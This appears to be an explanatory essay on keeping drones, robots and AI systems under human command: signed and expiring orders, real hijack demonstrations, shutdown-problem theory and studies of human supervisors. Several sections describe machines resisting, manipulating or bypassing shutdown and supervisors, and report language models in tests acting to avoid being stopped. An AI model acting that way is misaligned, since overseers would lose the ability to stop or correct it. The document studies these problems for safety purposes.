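A code that checks whether the sender knows a secret does not necessarily protect the content of the order. *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates this with a toy scheme. A commander sends a three-digit number, in which even means "attack Russia" and odd means "attack China". A genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337, so the only genuine orders are 12, 349 and 686. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has one chance in 337 of forging an order. But after intercepting a 12, the enemy can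 add 337 and send 349, which redirects the missiles from Russia to China.

*Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional signature for messages sent over MAVLink, a widely used open protocol for controlling drones. The drone and its ground station share a secret key. The sender feeds the key, the whole message and the time into a mathematical function and attaches 48 bits of the result as the signature. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Changing one digit of the order changes the result unpredictably, so a forger without the key has one chance in 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, at each guess. At 1,000 guesses a second, the forger would need about 9,000 years on average to succeed.

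An attacker could still record a genuine "take off" order and replay it later. The timestamp in each signed message prevents this. A drone using MAVLink signing rejects any signed message older than the last one it accepted on the same link, and any message more than a minute behind its own clock.

Anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also create one, so if a whole fleet uses the same key, a thief who extracts it from one captured drone can command the rest. Digital signatures in the stricter sense avoid this weakness because they use a public-key system, in which the drone holds only a key for checking orders and cannot produce them. Alternatively, each machine can have a different shared key. Weapon designers similarly decided in the 1960s that weapons could not all have the same code, because a repair crew might learn the code of one.

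Many drones don't protect their command links unless someone turns protection on. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, guidance from the makers of a common open-source autopilot, MAVLink messages are unauthenticated by default to make development easier, and the company that builds or configures the drone is responsible for securing the link. Signing authenticates messages but does not encrypt them. An owner who loses every copy of the key has to recover the drone by hand, because a way to reset it by radio would also help a thief.

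A valid signature shows who sent an order and that it is recent, but it does not limit what the order allows. To set limits, the order has to specify the machine, the task, the area and the time at which the permission ends, and the machine has to check all of these before it acts. This is pre-authorisation in a form that software can enforce. An expiry time takes effect without another message, whereas a recall can fail to arrive, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the recall code reaches every bomber except the one with a damaged radio.

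### A drone whose order runs out

Finally, an order should specify what the machine does when its permission ends and nobody can renew it. This is easy for a nuclear weapon, which can stay locked in its bunker, but harder for a drone in flight, which cannot just stop.

Suppose a delivery drone leaves its depot at 14:00 for a customer 9 kilometres away. It flies at 15 metres a second and should arrive at 14:10, so the operator signs an order that expires at 14:12. A headwind of 5 metres a second slows the drone to 10 metres a second. At 14:08 it loses contact behind a hill, and at 14:12, still out of contact, it has covered 7.2 kilometres. It has 14 minutes of battery left and could fly home at 20 metres a second with the wind behind it.

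| Default | What happens | Battery left at the end | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the delivery | Arrives 14:15, home 14:23 | 3 minutes | The expiry time has no effect |
| Return at once | Home 14:18 | 8 minutes | The parcel is late, even if nothing was wrong |
| Hover 5 minutes, then return | Home 14:23 if contact does not resume | 3 minutes | Most of the spare battery, and 5 minutes in other aircraft's way |
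| Land at once | On the ground within a minute | About 13 minutes | It may come down on a road or a pond, and someone must fetch it |

Finishing the delivery seems sensible if the hill blocked the renewal, but the operator may have withheld it because an air ambulance was landing in the customer's street. If one silence in 100 has a cause like that, returning is the better policy whenever the harm from carrying on is more than 99 times the cost of a failed delivery. If a failed delivery costs $10, the threshold is $990, and a collision with a helicopter would cost far more. The calculation is different for a drone carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, because a failed delivery may be fatal.

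The default also determines what an attacker can achieve by jamming, which requires no key. If drones land at once, the attacker can force a parcel to the ground, where someone can steal it. If they return, the attacker can shut down the delivery service, and if they carry on, the attacker can prevent a recall. Returning is probably the best general choice here, provided that the order authorises it. An order that expired completely at 14:12 would leave the drone with no permission to fly home, so the operator should set a later expiry time for the return flight than for the delivery.

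The US Federal Aviation Administration's draft rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight would require operators to have procedures for lost links (Pillsbury, *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*). They would also have to protect the command link against manipulation (Autonomy Global, *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*). The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

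### RAND's proposals for robots

Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, extend these ideas to robots that an advanced AI might control or hijack. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, are concerned that millions of robots could be one software update away from taking an attacker's orders. The attacker might be a hostile state or an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They offer a list of example policies, several of which concern authorisation:

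- An AGI may not build or download the software that controls a robot without direct human authorisation and supervision.
- Mobile robots may not receive wireless signals except from authorised sources, such as an encrypted channel to a human controller.
- Robots receive software updates only while they are at rest and wired to an authorised charging station.
- Robots carry a receiver for a remote safe-shutdown command. A robot that shuts down should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to await repair.

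The list also includes speed and strength limits, beacons that broadcast a robot's location and status, and receivers that respond to "keep away" transmitters around places such as oil refineries.

Requiring a person to authorise new control software would make somebody answerable for it, but that person might not understand it, since few people could find a hidden fault in a large program written by a more capable system. The rule on wired updates removes one remote route into the robot. Vermeer and colleagues also expect it to ensure that robots get regular and urgent updates, but a robot with a newly discovered flaw would stay vulnerable until it next reached a station. The keep-away receivers are harder to reconcile with the ban on unauthorised reception. Every passing drone must respond to a refinery's transmitter, so anyone with a similar transmitter could herd the drones unless they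 can check a signature on the signal.

Vermeer and colleagues say that their examples would need careful work on practical trade-offs, and that few if any broad restrictions on what robots can do would avoid economic harm, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They doubt that bans would be easy to enforce, because malicious builders would ignore them, honest companies might satisfy the wording while evading the purpose, and inspectors could struggle to keep up with the number of robots. They therefore prefer most limits to depend on where a robot works, with outright bans for extreme cases such as armed, generally capable robots in civilian hands.

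### What testers have taken over

The dangers on RAND's list are partly hypothetical, but security researchers have already taken control of cars, ships and robots, usually with the owner's consent.

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway near St Louis. They disabled the accelerator and later, in a car park, the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a USB stick with corrected software, and the mobile network blocked the access the two had used. The USB stick was in effect a wired update of the kind RAND recommends, and it protected only the cars whose owners or dealers installed it.

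A machine under signed orders can keep to a permitted area only if it knows where it is, and false satellite-navigation signals can mislead it without interfering with the command link. In 2013, a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys sent such signals to a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The yacht turned off its course while the bridge display showed it going straight, and no alarm sounded. A manufacturer could not fix the problem with a recall, because civilian satellite signals carried no proof of origin. Crews can compare the satellite position with radar and compass readings, and since July 2025 Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation messages to receivers that can check them.

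In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed weaknesses in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree that let an attacker within radio range take complete control of a robot. The compromised robot could then take over others nearby without further help. Makris and Finisterre had reported the problem to Unitree months earlier and published after the company stopped replying. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them as updates.

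In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could interfere. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, had remote access to its battery and power controls for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not steer it. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates remotely. Ruter did not find that anyone had misused the access. It announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began work on barriers between the buses and outside systems, including a way to inspect updates before they reach the buses. It also noted that staff could disconnect the Yutong bus by removing its SIM card.

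These four cases show that an attacker can take over a machine by another route even when its command link is secure. We can't estimate from them how common such weaknesses are, because researchers choose promising targets and publish their successes.

### Rules for vehicles and ships

UN Regulation 155 is meant to cover every route for a cyberattack on a road vehicle. The European Union has applied it to every new car, van, lorry and bus since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. A manufacturer must run an approved system for managing cyber risks from design until after the vehicle is on the road. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. After sale, it must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider, including attacks through the manufacturer's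 own servers and abuse by its staff. The regulation does not prescribe particular locks or codes, and it leaves the manufacturer in charge of much of the protection against the manufacturer itself, so it offers little reassurance to a bus operator with Ruter's concerns.

For ships, the equivalent rules are E26 and E27 of the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members inspect and certify most of the world's merchant fleet. They apply to new ships ordered since 1 July 2024. E26 covers the whole ship. Its networks must be divided into zones, and the crew must be able to isolate them, run essential equipment from local controls, and bring affected systems to a minimal-risk condition. E27 covers individual systems, such as steering and propulsion. If a system can be reached from an outside network, it must refuse remote access until authorised people on board approve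 it, and those people must be able to end the session.

That last requirement means that anyone ashore needs approval from the people on board. It works well on an ordinary cargo ship, where a technician on another continent can repair the engine software, but only with the crew's knowledge. An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to approve the session or cut it off, so its designers have to replace the person with something else.

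### The override as a way in

Critics argue that every remote override gives attackers a new target, as Boeing's patented anti-hijacking autopilot would have done. The Oslo test supports a milder version of this objection, since the link that lets a manufacturer repair a bus may also let it stop the bus. The Jeep and Unitree cases support it less, because the researchers got in through features intended for entertainment and convenience, and leaving out a remote stop would not have prevented that.

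One reply is to restrict what the remote command can do. Imagine a fleet of 100,000 driverless cars with a remote stop that prevents 20 crashes a year, and an attacker who has one chance in 1,000 each year of capturing it and halting every car at once. On average, the stop prevents more crashes than it causes unless such an attack would cause more than 20,000 crashes (20 ÷ 0.001), or one for every five cars. An attacker who could steer the cars might well cause that many, but one who could only make them brake and pull over probably would not. Stopped cars could still block ambulances, and Vermeer and colleagues include blocked highways in their scenario of an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Nobody has measured the chance of capture, so the example supports only a preference for remote commands that stop cars over those that steer them.

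Designers can also make large commands harder to give than small ones. One member of staff might be able to stop one car, while stopping the whole fleet would take two people with separate keys. This is a form of the two-person rule, and it has the same problem as the "always" half of the nuclear dilemma. If a faulty update has just reached every car, the fleet can't be stopped until the second person is available.

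Protection against the manufacturer could work in a similar way. A bus could accept an update only if both the manufacturer and the operator had signed it, so that neither could change the software alone. This would delay fixes for dangerous flaws while the operator checked them, and most bus companies employ few people who could tell a good update from a bad one.

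## Formal models of whether a machine would accept a human veto

A correctly signed order to stop achieves nothing if the machine has already acted to avoid it. This problem arises with machines that can predict that someone may stop them and can act to prevent it. It is not a concern for most machines. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero presumably has no information about its off switch and no move that could affect it, so whether it stops depends only on people.

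Computer scientists and philosophers use simple mathematical models to study whether a machine would accept a human veto. In most of these models, a machine "prefers" an option only in the sense that it reliably chooses it. These models can therefore apply even if machines have no will, as Samuel claimed in his reply to Wiener.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering a single action. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure of the action's value to her, *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The outcome is worth *U* if the robot acts and 0 if it is switched off.

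A faultless person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting for her is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action could turn out either well or badly. The robot gains because her choice tells it something about *U*. It would gain nothing by leaving the decision to a random event, such as lightning striking the switch.

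Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Waiting for a person who never errs has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because she blocks the action when *U* is −5.

If the person instead makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, for good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth 9 − 9.5*e*. This drops below 8.5 once *e* exceeds about 5.3 per cent, and the robot then does better by not asking. The robot's choice depends on the error rate it expects, which may differ from the rate measured in experiments on supervisors.

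Most of the loss comes from wrongful vetoes, which lower the expected value of waiting by 9*e*, while wrongful approvals lower it by only 0.5*e*. If the supervisor approves everything, waiting is worth 8.5, the same as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to bypass her even though she protects nobody. If she catches every harmful action but also vetoes more than one good action in 18, waiting is worth less than acting at once, and the robot has a reason to bypass her. In this example, an over-cautious supervisor is therefore more likely to be bypassed than an inattentive one. The robot would tolerate more errors if the stakes were higher. With a bad outcome of −50 instead of −5, it would go on asking until the error rate reached about 36 per cent.

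Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always defer. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. They leave out losses from delay. In the example with a faultless person, waiting is worth only 0.5 more than acting, so the robot has no reason to ask if the delay would lose more than 0.5.

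### When the machine is confidently wrong

The robot defers only if it is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives cases in which this condition fails and a machine with a mistaken model of human values ignores a command to shut down. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the more general theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values by observing her.

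For example, suppose a robot puts the chance that its action is harmful at 1 in 1,000 and the person's error rate at 5 per cent. If she vetoes the action, the robot should raise its estimate of the chance of harm to only about 1.9 per cent, because a human mistake is still the more likely explanation. With the same payoffs as before, it would carry on. If the true chance of harm was 1 in 10, the designers' mistaken estimate has made the veto useless. The paper concludes that unless designers get such things right, the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

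Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already made a similar point in *Corrigibility*, using the example of a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how to do it. The machine might experiment to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them, because it is unsure only about which drug to use, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

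Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly accept this. They write that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, so designers need to represent uncertainty accurately. They also note that the person in their game is the only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

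*The Veto Variable* (2026), by contrast, argues that a human veto is a disadvantage to a machine with a settled goal, whatever the goal is. It grants that the veto can become a benefit if the machine is uncertain of its goal and the person's choices are informative, and calls this the strongest reply to its own argument. It also gives weight to AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that training which rewards deference could make deference stable. Its remaining concern is that deference learned in training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The off-switch game does not address this concern because it does not model training.

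### Rewarding a machine for shutting down

Soares and colleagues ask for more than a machine that tolerates its off switch. To solve what they call the shutdown problem, a machine must meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It does not try to cause the pressing of the button.
4. Any machines or subsystems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
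5. Otherwise it does its normal work as well as it can.

An obvious approach is to give the machine a fixed reward for shutting down on command. Suppose its normal work is worth 10, the reward for shutting down is *c*, and the chance that people will press the shutdown button is 50 per cent. The machine can give up 1 unit of work to manipulate them, either lowering that chance to 10 per cent or raising it to 90 per cent.

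| The machine's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Make a press unlikely | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a press likely | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If *c* is below 7.75, the machine does best by preventing the press, and if *c* is above 10.25, it does best by causing it. It leaves people alone only between those values. That range narrows as the machine loses less by manipulating people. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. Designers could set *c* to exactly 10, but if the machine later finds more valuable work, worth 15, that reward is too low. If the reward is too high, a machine that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful so that people press it.

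*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building machines whose final goal is to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone, which would also warn its makers of what it could do. One objection is that the machine would manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. The proposal looks better suited to software than to a lorry on a motorway, which has to reach a safe state before it shuts down.

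Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for interfering with the button. A penalty gives the machine a reason to look for interference that the penalty does not cover, and they think a machine that runs such a search is dangerous even if its makers expect it to find nothing. They compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed a more promising idea, called utility indifference, which is to keep adjusting the reward so that shutting down is always worth exactly what the machine would expect from carrying on. A machine built this way will not give up any work to make the shutdown button more or less likely to be pressed. It will still shut down when told to, but until then it behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues show that this has two bad effects.

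The machine has no reason to pass the safeguard on. In their example, a machine writes the control software for heavy equipment on a building site. It would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the equipment stop on command, because it plans as if that command will never come. A second, stranger effect arises when the machine can influence whether its own shutdown button is pressed. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, and the machine counts only the cases where it stays unpressed, so it values this plan at 10. It builds the arm, even though doing so does not make heads any more likely.

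### Putting deference first

Two formal results from 2025 suggest that the problem comes from combining all of a machine's objectives into one score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a machine satisfy all five requirements in every environment of a broad class. In these environments, the machine can switch itself off, after which it receives no reward, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proposes giving the machine several separate objectives in a fixed order of priority, and proves limited guarantees for this approach.

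*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends a model in which a machine learns a person's preferences. In the extended version, the person also sends a shutdown instruction, which the machine can block or cause. Among other things, the paper requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other. "Non-Archimedean" describes values that no amount of a lesser value can outweigh. If the penalty for resisting a stop is 100 points, a job worth 101 points justifies resisting, but if obeying a stop ranks above all jobs, no job can justify it.

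Soares and colleagues had noticed that a strict ranking has its own problem. A machine that must put preserving its shutdown function above everything else could use its resources to check repeatedly that the function still works. An uncrewed ship that did this would obey a shutdown order but deliver little cargo.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a more optimistic result, a way to convert a given goal into one that makes the machine accept updates and shutdown. The converted goal meets all of the requirements except the one about new machines, which an extension addresses. This does not necessarily contradict the impossibility proof, which rules out a single reward function that works across a whole class of environments but not success under narrower assumptions. The method works even for a machine that has a model of itself, which a robot probably needs. But whether stopping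 would hurt anyone still depends on the original goal, so a vehicle's designers would have to specify a safe state in that goal.

### Machines that learn from being stopped

The models so far concern machines that take the button into account when they plan. A machine can also learn to avoid being stopped without planning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going out to fetch them. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although fetching boxes is the more important job. A driverless car that learned this way might avoid streets where its supervisors tend to stop it.

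"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats interruptions as part of the robot rather than part of its world. While interrupted, the robot follows a different set of instructions, such as "stop moving", and afterwards it should learn as if it will never be interrupted again. Under the paper's definition, a learning method is safely interruptible if the bias from interruptions disappears in the long run.

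Some standard methods already have this property. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, even if an operator forced the robot to do something else. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the robot actually took, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to use the action the robot would have chosen itself.

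Their proofs for these methods assume a limited number of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other and tries out infinitely often. A real car cannot do this, because some of its mistakes are permanent. The proofs also assume that the designers have specified the task correctly. Orseau and Armstrong partly address the concern about simple environments by proving a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any predictable, computable world. But they leave open whether the result extends to policy search, a family of methods that engineers now often use to train robots.

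A machine that expects no further interruptions will also not prepare for them. If a robot has to stop at two every morning, its owner would like it to put down whatever it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong say scheduled stops may need a completely different solution. In a fleet, stopping one car changes what the cars behind it experience and learn, so *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) redefines safe interruptibility for several machines that learn at the same time.

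### Thornley's theorems and his remedy

Thornley's three theorems cover a wider range of machines than the results of Soares and colleagues. The first is that, under a few conditions, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. One condition is that the machine has no preference against tampering as such.

The second result is that a useful machine will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Thornley assumes that the machine always prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length, and that its preferences are consistent and complete (it can rank any two outcomes or call them exactly equal). Such a machine can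 be neutral about at most 6 of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem shows that, under similar conditions, more patient machines are willing to give up more to avoid being shut down. For example, a machine that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today is willing to give up all 50 of today's facts to avoid being shut down tomorrow. This matters because machines need patience to do long tasks.

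Designers may be able to escape the conclusion of a theorem of this kind by building a machine that breaks one of its conditions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to break completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible course of the machine's working life. The machine would prefer more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts either contains. People have milder gaps in their preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips.

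Thornley considers a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip at the start but is much more likely to run for longer.

| | If stopped early | If stopped late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

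An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown, whereas a POST machine compares the options one length at a time. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it 1 instead of 0 if it stops early and 3 instead of 2 if it stops late. The main attraction of the proposal is that this doesn't require a better goal, so designers need not first teach the machine everything that people value.

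Thornley argues that a machine with no preference between short and long runs would not choose at random between resisting a veto and allowing it, because a competent machine never treats any run length as impossible. Its real choices are therefore between gambles that cover the same lengths, as in the table, and the rule gives a definite answer for those. The guarantee depends on resistance reducing the number of paperclips the machine can make in a run of a given length. If disabling a supervisor also removed an obstacle to the work, resisting might produce more paperclips at every length, and the proof would not apply.

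In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose a way to train this disposition. The machine receives less reward each time it repeats a run length, and it cannot see its earlier choices, so its best policy is to vary the length at random. The method worked well on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad argues that such training makes machines less useful. On one such grid, the agent gets two moves, or five if it first steps on a certain square, and it can collect more coins in five. A POST agent still chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. Thornley had already answered a similar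 comparison by pointing out that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the two outcomes, and a POST machine does not. This shows that the machine is consistent, but its owner does have a preference. For example, if a delivery robot's designers counted an empty battery as a shutdown, the robot might not spend a minute recharging just to stay in service.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show much about machines that people have asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A machine that gives some weight to human wishes might likewise prefer to keep running until someone objects, and an urgent objection is evidence that something is wrong. Thornley worries that nobody can check whether training has made a machine's respect for human wishes general and strong enough. A machine might learn to avoid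 only the kinds of interference that its trainers thought of.

Thorstad's argument is about catastrophes that threaten humanity, where a machine with even a little concern for people would plausibly stop. The argument is less reassuring for an autonomous lorry, which would not endanger humanity if it ignored one stop order in 1,000 but could kill someone.

### From the proof to the built machine

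In some tests, language models, including one controlling a robot, have acted to avoid being stopped. Thorstad reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attribute such results to unclear instructions. When they spelled out what complying involved, the resistance disappeared in all three leading models they tried. This is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation as the explanation. It is less reassuring about whether a machine would stay under human command, because people give unclear orders in emergencies, and a stop order should work even when it conflicts with an earlier instruction.

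The theorems cannot settle which explanation is right. They describe how a machine with given preferences and beliefs will behave, but a trained neural network does not come with a list of its preferences. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in 2023 by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the situations the machine has met. In some new situations, most of those goals give the machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. That is right about similar cases, but it gives an engineer no way to judge how similar a real emergency is to the training.

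The negative results are easier to use. A designer planning to use a fixed shutdown reward can see from a few lines of algebra that it will fail unless the reward is almost exactly right, and testing at a single value would not reveal this. A positive result, such as Thornley's, gives the designer something to train for and test, but it does not give the probability that a particular ship or robot will obey.

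That probability has to come from trials. If a machine obeyed about 3,000 stop orders in a row, its makers could be 95 per cent confident that it disobeys fewer than one in 1,000, but only under conditions like those of the trials.

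## Experiments on how well people supervise automated machines

Even if a machine obeys every stop order, someone must notice when it should stop. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to make people worse at this. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated the work because they thought operators were unreliable. The engineers left operators the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

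People are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot attend properly for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can copy down readings without paying attention to them.

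Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. They also need to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A remote worker who receives a question from a driverless car has no such preparation. An officer ashore with 85 seconds to save a ship has longer than most drivers, but far less time than those plant operators had.

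Bainbridge argued that when a computer is used because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called supervising the computer in this way "an impossible task".

Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies and contains few measurements. Later researchers have taken many measurements, mostly of drivers.

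### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers usually measure takeover time from an alert, or the first sign of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 30 metres a second covers about 82 metres in that time and needs another 56 to stop under hard braking. Averages for particular test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects the extra time they had.

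The overall average probably understates how long drivers take to respond, because it leaves out people who never responded and because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, which gave them practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe.

Nearly all these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calculates a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four car manufacturers. Real danger may make people react faster, but drivers of manufacturers' test cars are also likely to expect faults. Even 1.14 seconds is too long for some cars. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*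 describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned the driver on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane.

Drivers who respond to an alert by touching the brake still need time to take control of the situation. Experimenters often allow 7 seconds between the alert and the hazard, but several have found this too short. Liang and colleagues compared the times that different researchers recommended. Drivers took about 2.65 seconds to make their first action, and the average recommended time left them 6 seconds after that.

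Recordings from ordinary roads also show that danger can grow after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off, and measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

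This does not mean that the drivers made things worse, since they often intervened because the gap was closing, and brakes need time to work. Wang and Zhou estimate that drivers resolved about three-quarters of these conflicts within five seconds. But the recordings include only cases in which a driver took over. They leave out drivers who failed to notice a hazard and did nothing, so they cannot show how well drivers watch.

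### Following a machine that is wrong

A supervisor may be awake and have enough time but still trust the machine too much. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this with a staged fire. A robot led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When each volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it enter the wrong room.

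Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a project with 42 volunteers, most of them students. The volunteers who heard an experimenter say that the robot had broken down followed it too. Volunteers began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, since there was smoke along the route the volunteers knew. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust, but fewer people faced that test. The group was also small. Even if one person in ten would refuse to follow such a robot, there is about a 6 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 26 would refuse.

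*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on military judgements. The researchers asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. After five untimed practice pictures, participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in testing.

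Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence among people who know a little, and treat it as a sign of automation bias. But changing an answer is not always an error. The average participant got only 2.65 of the 5 practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser, so the rates show how much people relied on the AI more clearly than whether they relied on it too much.

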